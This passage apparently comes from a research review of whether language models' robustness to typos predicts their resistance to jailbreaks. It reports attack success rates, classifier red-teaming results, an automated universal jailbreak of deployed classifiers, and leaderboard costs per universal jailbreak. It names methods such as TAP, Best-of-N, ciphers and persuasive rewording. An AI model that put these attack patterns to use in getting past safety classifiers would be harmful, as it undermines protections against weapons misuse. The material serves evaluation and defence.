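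An old list can even make a defence look good when it does nothing. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, dropped AdvBench from their tests because undefended models complied with only 0.7% of its prompts. They used 300 HarmBench requests instead. They sent each one once as a fixed prompt, then gave a small attacker model up to ten attempts to write its own. These are the success rates on Qwen2.5 7B in percent:

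| Defence | Fixed prompts | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 |
| Safety reminder after the user's message | 23.3 | 60.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 |
| Both, plus a check of the reply | 9.7 | 45.0 |

In the combined defence, the model rereads its reply in a new conversation and replaces it with a refusal if the reply looks harmful. This gave the lowest attack success rates in both tests, but the model also refused 19.6% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, up from 9.6%. An earlier design was meant to avoid these extra refusals by protecting only the requests that a classifier rated as risky. The classifier rated 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks.

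Most of the increase came from having more attempts. On both models in the study, the success rate of the attacker's first attempt was within seven percentage points of the fixed prompts' rate. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw Qwen's replies and knew only that its earlier attempts had failed succeeded on 70 with no defence and 41 with the combined defence. So a developer could make a fixed test more realistic just by generating ten new prompts per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, testing with the fixed prompts also ranked two of the defences in the wrong order.

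The same gap appears on much stronger models. The campaign against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 described earlier, from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), included six fixed disguises, such as ciphers and DAN-style role-play. In about 47,000 attempts on each model, the disguises succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, so they worked for at most 1.0% of the 7,826 requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. TAP, which rewrites its prompts after each reply, worked for 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5.

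Newer models don't always resist jailbreaks better than older ones. A single persuasive rewording, with no feedback, succeeded on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of requests to its successor, Fable 5.1. The attacker model changed between the two tests, which may explain part of the increase, but a developer can't assume that the result for one version still holds for the next.

### Constitutional Classifiers

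Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the strongest candidate for a defence that works. They are separate models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Another model uses it to generate training examples, which software then translates, rewords and disguises as jailbreaks. In the first version, one classifier read the user's message, and another scored the answer as it appeared and could stop it partway through.

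In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence, and 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts. One apparent success exploited a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers didn't count it, though a real attacker could have used the same bug.

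The prototype, which underwent 3,000 hours of human testing, would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to deploy. The better-known figures, 23.7% more computing and a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, are for a later version. Sharma and colleagues tested that version only with automated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got at least one answer spent about 3,700 hours on the task in total. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days. Four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak, so a five-day test would have missed all four. The task was easier than a real attack because a grader told participants whether each answer was good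 enough and Anthropic didn't fix weaknesses as they appeared.

Attackers also learned to get answers in code words that looked harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the response, an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. To reduce the cost, the final system first applies a cheap probe, a simple calculation on activations that the chatbot has already produced. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the larger classifier. These are the results of the red-teaming programme, where a serious flaw means an attack that answered more than five of the eight questions:

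| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Its refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing. A defence that adds so little computing and makes people work for weeks is a real achievement. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had a comparable record of human testing.

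The absence of universal jailbreaks in the final system is weaker evidence than it looks, because that system faced the fewest attempts. At the oldest system's rate, its 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with about a 32% chance of producing none. This estimate assumes that universal jailbreaks are found at random at a steady average rate, which is only roughly true, and the questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Still, the test can't rule out that the final system is no harder to break completely than the oldest one.

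More generally, if n independent attempts all fail, the chance p that any one attempt succeeds is probably small. Setting

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so 198,000 failures suggest, with 95% confidence, that p is below about one in 66,000. But this limit applies only to further attempts of the same kind by similar people. The two-stage system shows how much that matters. The programme's 569,000 attempts found no universal jailbreak, yet experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also describes weaknesses that government testers found in the classifiers, both before and after deployment.

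### An automated attack on deployed classifiers

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. Against Anthropic's system, the attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as the red-teamers had made against the final system.

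The two results don't contradict each other, because *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) tested the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025, four days before the new system's trial began. But the newer design doesn't seem to be immune. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, the same attack nearly always got past an exchange classifier, which is the newer type of filter.

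The low price does not include the months UK AISI spent developing the attack, which were most of the work. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. The companies had also agreed not to ban the accounts the institute used. An ordinary account would probably have been banned for repeated flags long before the attack was finished.

The institute concluded that better classifiers alone may not be enough, and that developers should monitor for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one separately. An attacker who needs hundreds of thousands of queries leaves a record of many blocked messages. The test accounts were exempt from bans, so the test measured how well the classifiers resisted the attack but not whether monitoring would have stopped it in time.

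## Whether resistance to noise predicts resistance to attack

Coping well with typos probably doesn't show that a current chatbot will resist jailbreaks. If it did, developers would save a lot of work, because a single Brittlebench run on an open model takes 5 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor, whereas red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier system.

### Both tests on the same models

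*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was more robust to altered text, including text rewritten in unusual styles. But it was more vulnerable to jailbreak prompts, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely. Two models from one company can't establish a general pattern, but they show that a model can outperform another on one test and still do worse on the other.

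Results are harder to compare across separate studies. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest average loss across Brittlebench's four groups of perturbations, but the second-lowest attack success rate of the seven models that Niloy and Rahaman tested. This may not be another reversal, because Zhang and colleagues jailbroke the same model on 89 of 100 requests by trying up to 100 random variations of each. Resistance to noise also varies with the type of noise. Qwen3 8B lost 16.5 points to the worst kind of padding and 0.6 to the worst paraphrase.

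A convincing study would run the same perturbations and the same attacks, with the same budget, on many models. With four models, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24. With eight, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The study would also have to account for general ability, which might improve both scores without either kind of resistance contributing to the other. If N is resistance to noise, A is resistance to attack and C is general ability, the correlation that remains after allowing for ability is

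$$r_{NA\cdot C} = \frac{r_{NA} - r_{NC}\,r_{AC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NC}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}}.$$

As a made-up example, suppose resistance to noise and resistance to attack have a correlation of 0.4, and their correlations with ability are 0.6 and 0.5. Controlling for ability reduces the correlation between them to 0.14, so a noise test would add little to what a developer could guess about resistance to attack from an ordinary exam score.

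### Current models under attack

The *AI Security Leaderboard* gives the clearest comparison of leading models under attack, though it tests none of the same models as Brittlebench. In July 2026, FAR.AI wrote 360 requests for help with harmful tasks, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Its software combined 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public jailbreaks, into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together 500 more by hand. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

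| Model | Plain requests answered, out of 360 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

FAR.AI sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies gave real help. By that measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally safe, but their safety differed greatly under attack.

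The costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, and the two figures over $14,000 are statistical lower bounds for this kind of search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that a clean result doesn't certify a model as secure. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target, which cost more to run but can work better against the most robust models. Costs for individual areas are rough. For example, the launch post gives $24 for cyberattack help from Grok 4.5, while the technical report gives $206. The ranking is more reliable, since it stayed the same when FAR.AI varied its assumptions.

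Other models show an even larger gap between plain requests and attacks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (November 2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% under attack. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request, but three attacks each succeeded on nearly all of them. One was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

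Google and OpenAI have released newer models since the leaderboard tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A persistent attacker would try more than once, so these rates are best used for comparing models.

### Three models from one company

The leaderboard compares companies, which differ in many ways at once. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 requests. All three faced TAP, which rewrites its prompts after each reply, and a single persuasive rewording with no feedback. These are the success rates in percent:

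| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| TAP, all attempts | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| TAP, attempts that got a reply | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Persuasion, attempts that got a reply | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |
| Share of attempts that got a reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst overall, but its tests also used a newer attacker model, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The order of the other two depends less on such details. Fable 5 did best no matter how many of the five judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough.

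Fable 5 gave an empty reply to 44% of the attempts. When those replies are excluded, TAP succeeded about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, so much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from not answering. This comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the prompts Fable 5 answered may have been subtler than the ones it didn't. The gap between the models against persuasion remained after the same adjustment.

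The models also failed on different subjects. Attacks that asked for help developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on the other two. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time. Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, at 21.7%, and did worse there than the other two models. If a model's resistance to attacks on one subject predicts its resistance on another so poorly, its score on misspelled exam questions is unlikely to predict resistance to attacks any better.

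### Size and general ability

Larger models lose somewhat less accuracy to noise. In the Qwen3 family, for example, the worst word change lowered accuracy by 9.3 points in the model with four billion parameters and by 7.5 points in the one with 32 billion. But accuracy kept falling for both Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as Romanou and colleagues added more typos to the prompts.

Increasing a model's size seems to help even less against attacks unless the developer also trains the model to resist them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) covered models that differed in size by a factor of about 1,000. Without such training, larger models weren't consistently harder to attack, though they needed fewer examples to benefit from it.

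Greater ability can even help an attacker who disguises a request. The attack works only if the model can read the disguised text and then agrees to answer it:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{reads it}) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{reads it}).$$

Suppose a model can decode 30% of heavily scrambled requests and answers 20% of those, so the attack succeeds 6% of the time. If a new version can decode 90% and still answers 20% of those, the attack succeeds 18% of the time. To get back to 6%, the developer would have to cut the share of decoded requests that the model answers from 20% to about 7%.

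A perturbation benchmark mostly measures whether a model can read altered text, while safety training mostly changes whether it refuses harmful requests it understands. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that harmful requests written in Base64 worked far better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which apparently couldn't read most of them. A model that can't read noisy text does badly on a noise test but resists this kind of attack, so the two scores can move in opposite directions.

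### Time to reason

Reasoning before answering appears to help more against attacks than against noise. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 work step by step through questions with typos, missing common words or extra spaces. The noise still lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.38 percentage points, compared with 2.79 without reasoning. Reasoning did improve its accuracy in general, correcting 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong. But a judge model rated the reasoning as worse when the question was noisy, so the noise seems to have damaged the reasoning that was supposed to correct for it.

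OpenAI researchers got a much larger effect with attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more time to think when attacked. In many tests the attack success rate fell towards zero, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models on those attacks. Many of the tasks, such as arithmetic, had a clear right answer. Extra time helped less reliably with harmful requests, where the rules can be ambiguous about what is allowed.

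The difference may arise because a model given time to reason can check a request against its rules and detect an attempt to get around them. A typo breaks no rule, so this check would not catch it. However, the two studies used different models and kinds of reasoning, and neither ran both tests.

More reasoning is not enough to stop attacks. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings and still found dozens of universal jailbreaks. It first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium settings, and no attack worked well enough to become a universal jailbreak. Hagendorff and colleagues showed that attackers can use reasoning too, by having reasoning models write the jailbreaks.

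### Filters outside the model

A chatbot's resistance to attack should be able to improve without its resistance to noise improving. For example, a company can put a filter in front of its chatbot that blocks requests about nerve gas, but the filter will not help someone who misspells a chemistry question. The filter doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so its answers to harmless questions should stay the same.

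Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers suggest that a chatbot can become more resistant to attack without becoming more resistant to noise. The classifiers stopped most automated attacks, and refusals on real traffic hardly rose. If someone had run a perturbation benchmark on the chatbot before and after the classifiers were added, the two scores would probably have been almost the same.

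The leaderboard offers a second piece of evidence, because some companies filter some subjects much more heavily than others. FAR.AI recorded how often each company's system blocked a plain request before the model wrote anything:

| Area | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost of a universal jailbreak | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost of a universal jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked |
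|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 | 1% |
| Biological | 99% | none found | 82% | none found | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 | 88% |

Biology was the only area in which Gemini and Grok blocked most plain requests, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either. Both models were easy to break on every other subject. Expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against the version before Grok 4.5 and none against Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor in the other areas. A test using misspelled exam questions would not show the difference between subjects or the improvement between versions.

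A model can resist jailbreaks without blocking many requests in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only 1% of plain chemical requests this way, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in that area, so the model's training or a check on its replies must have stopped the attacks. Claude Fable 5 blocked every plain request in all five areas. Grok's partial filter for chemistry did little good, since chemistry was its easiest area to break.

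The argument is weaker for models with downloadable weights, since anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out. The remaining protection is in the model itself, where training might affect how it handles both noise and attacks. Some defences outside the model also change both scores. SmoothLLM, which scrambles copies of the prompt, made Llama-2 harder to attack with GCG and less accurate on ordinary questions.

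### A shared sensitivity to surface form

The opposing argument is that typos and jailbreaks expose the same flaw, because the model reacts to the form of the text when only its meaning should matter. If so, training a model to ignore form should improve its scores on both noise and attack tests.

Some jailbreak attacks use the same kinds of changes as a perturbation benchmark. Best-of-N, which uses changes such as scrambled letters and random capitals, got several leading models to comply with most harmful requests in 2024. A model whose refusals didn't depend on spelling would have been much harder to jailbreak this way.

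Tests on Anthropic's newer models suggest that resistance to disguised text doesn't ensure equal resistance to persuasive wording. Six fixed disguises, including ciphers, hardly ever worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. One persuasive rewording per request, written without any feedback, succeeded about 18 times as often per attempt on Opus 4.8 and 12 times as often on Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* concludes that the remaining weakness is "contextual, not lexical". The successful prompts used ordinary language and gave the model a plausible reason to help, such as security training.

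That conclusion is slightly oversimplified. The six disguises included role-play and an encyclopedia format, which change the context of a request as well as its form. Each request also got only one try per disguise, whereas Best-of-N may send thousands of versions. The results show that simple disguises rarely work on these models at the first attempt, but they don't show how well the models would resist a long random search.

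Still, models seem to have stayed sensitive to how a prompt is written for longer in ordinary questions than in refusals. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell 6.5 points under the worst word changes in Brittlebench, and Romanou and colleagues saw similar patterns in Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Mistral models. This may be because refusing needs less information than answering. A misspelled request for a bomb recipe is still obviously about bombs, but the answer to an exam question can depend on a single misspelled word, such as "not" or "greater".

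The shared flaw probably explains much of how older and smaller models fail, but it explains much less about cases where a model answers a correctly spelled request because the prompt gives a false reason for it.

### Using one score to plan the other test

If a model does well on a perturbation benchmark, its developer can expect it to cope with similar noise in similar questions. A good score is no reason to shorten the jailbreak tests and, if anything, is a reason to include more disguised requests, because the model can probably understand them.

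A poor score is a reason to do a quick extra check, though it doesn't show that the model is easy to jailbreak. The developer can run the same typo program on requests the model should refuse, generate a hundred versions of each, and count how many requests get a harmful answer. If many do, the refusals depend on spelling, but a count of zero rules out only one fairly weak attack.

A good result on a jailbreak test applies to the attacks, subjects and budget that the testers used, and to that version of the model with its filters in place. The test does not measure accuracy on noisy questions. The model may not even be useful, since a system can score well by returning nothing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that partly addresses this problem by also measuring whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with one that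 checks whether refusals hold under attack. Developers should look at that last result separately, because a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro can refuse almost every harmful request when asked plainly but almost none under attack.

A cheap attack test predicts the results of an expensive one much better than a noise test does. Across the five areas for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rates of FAR.AI's random attacks and its expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. This figure is based on only ten pairs of results from two weak models, and both sets of attacks used the same building blocks. The random attacks were chosen without looking at the model's replies, as the typos in a perturbation benchmark are, but they were still informative because they used known jailbreak methods on requests that the models should refuse. A developer with little money for testing could therefore start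 with a random sample of known attacks, then pay experts to concentrate on the areas where those attacks succeed most often.
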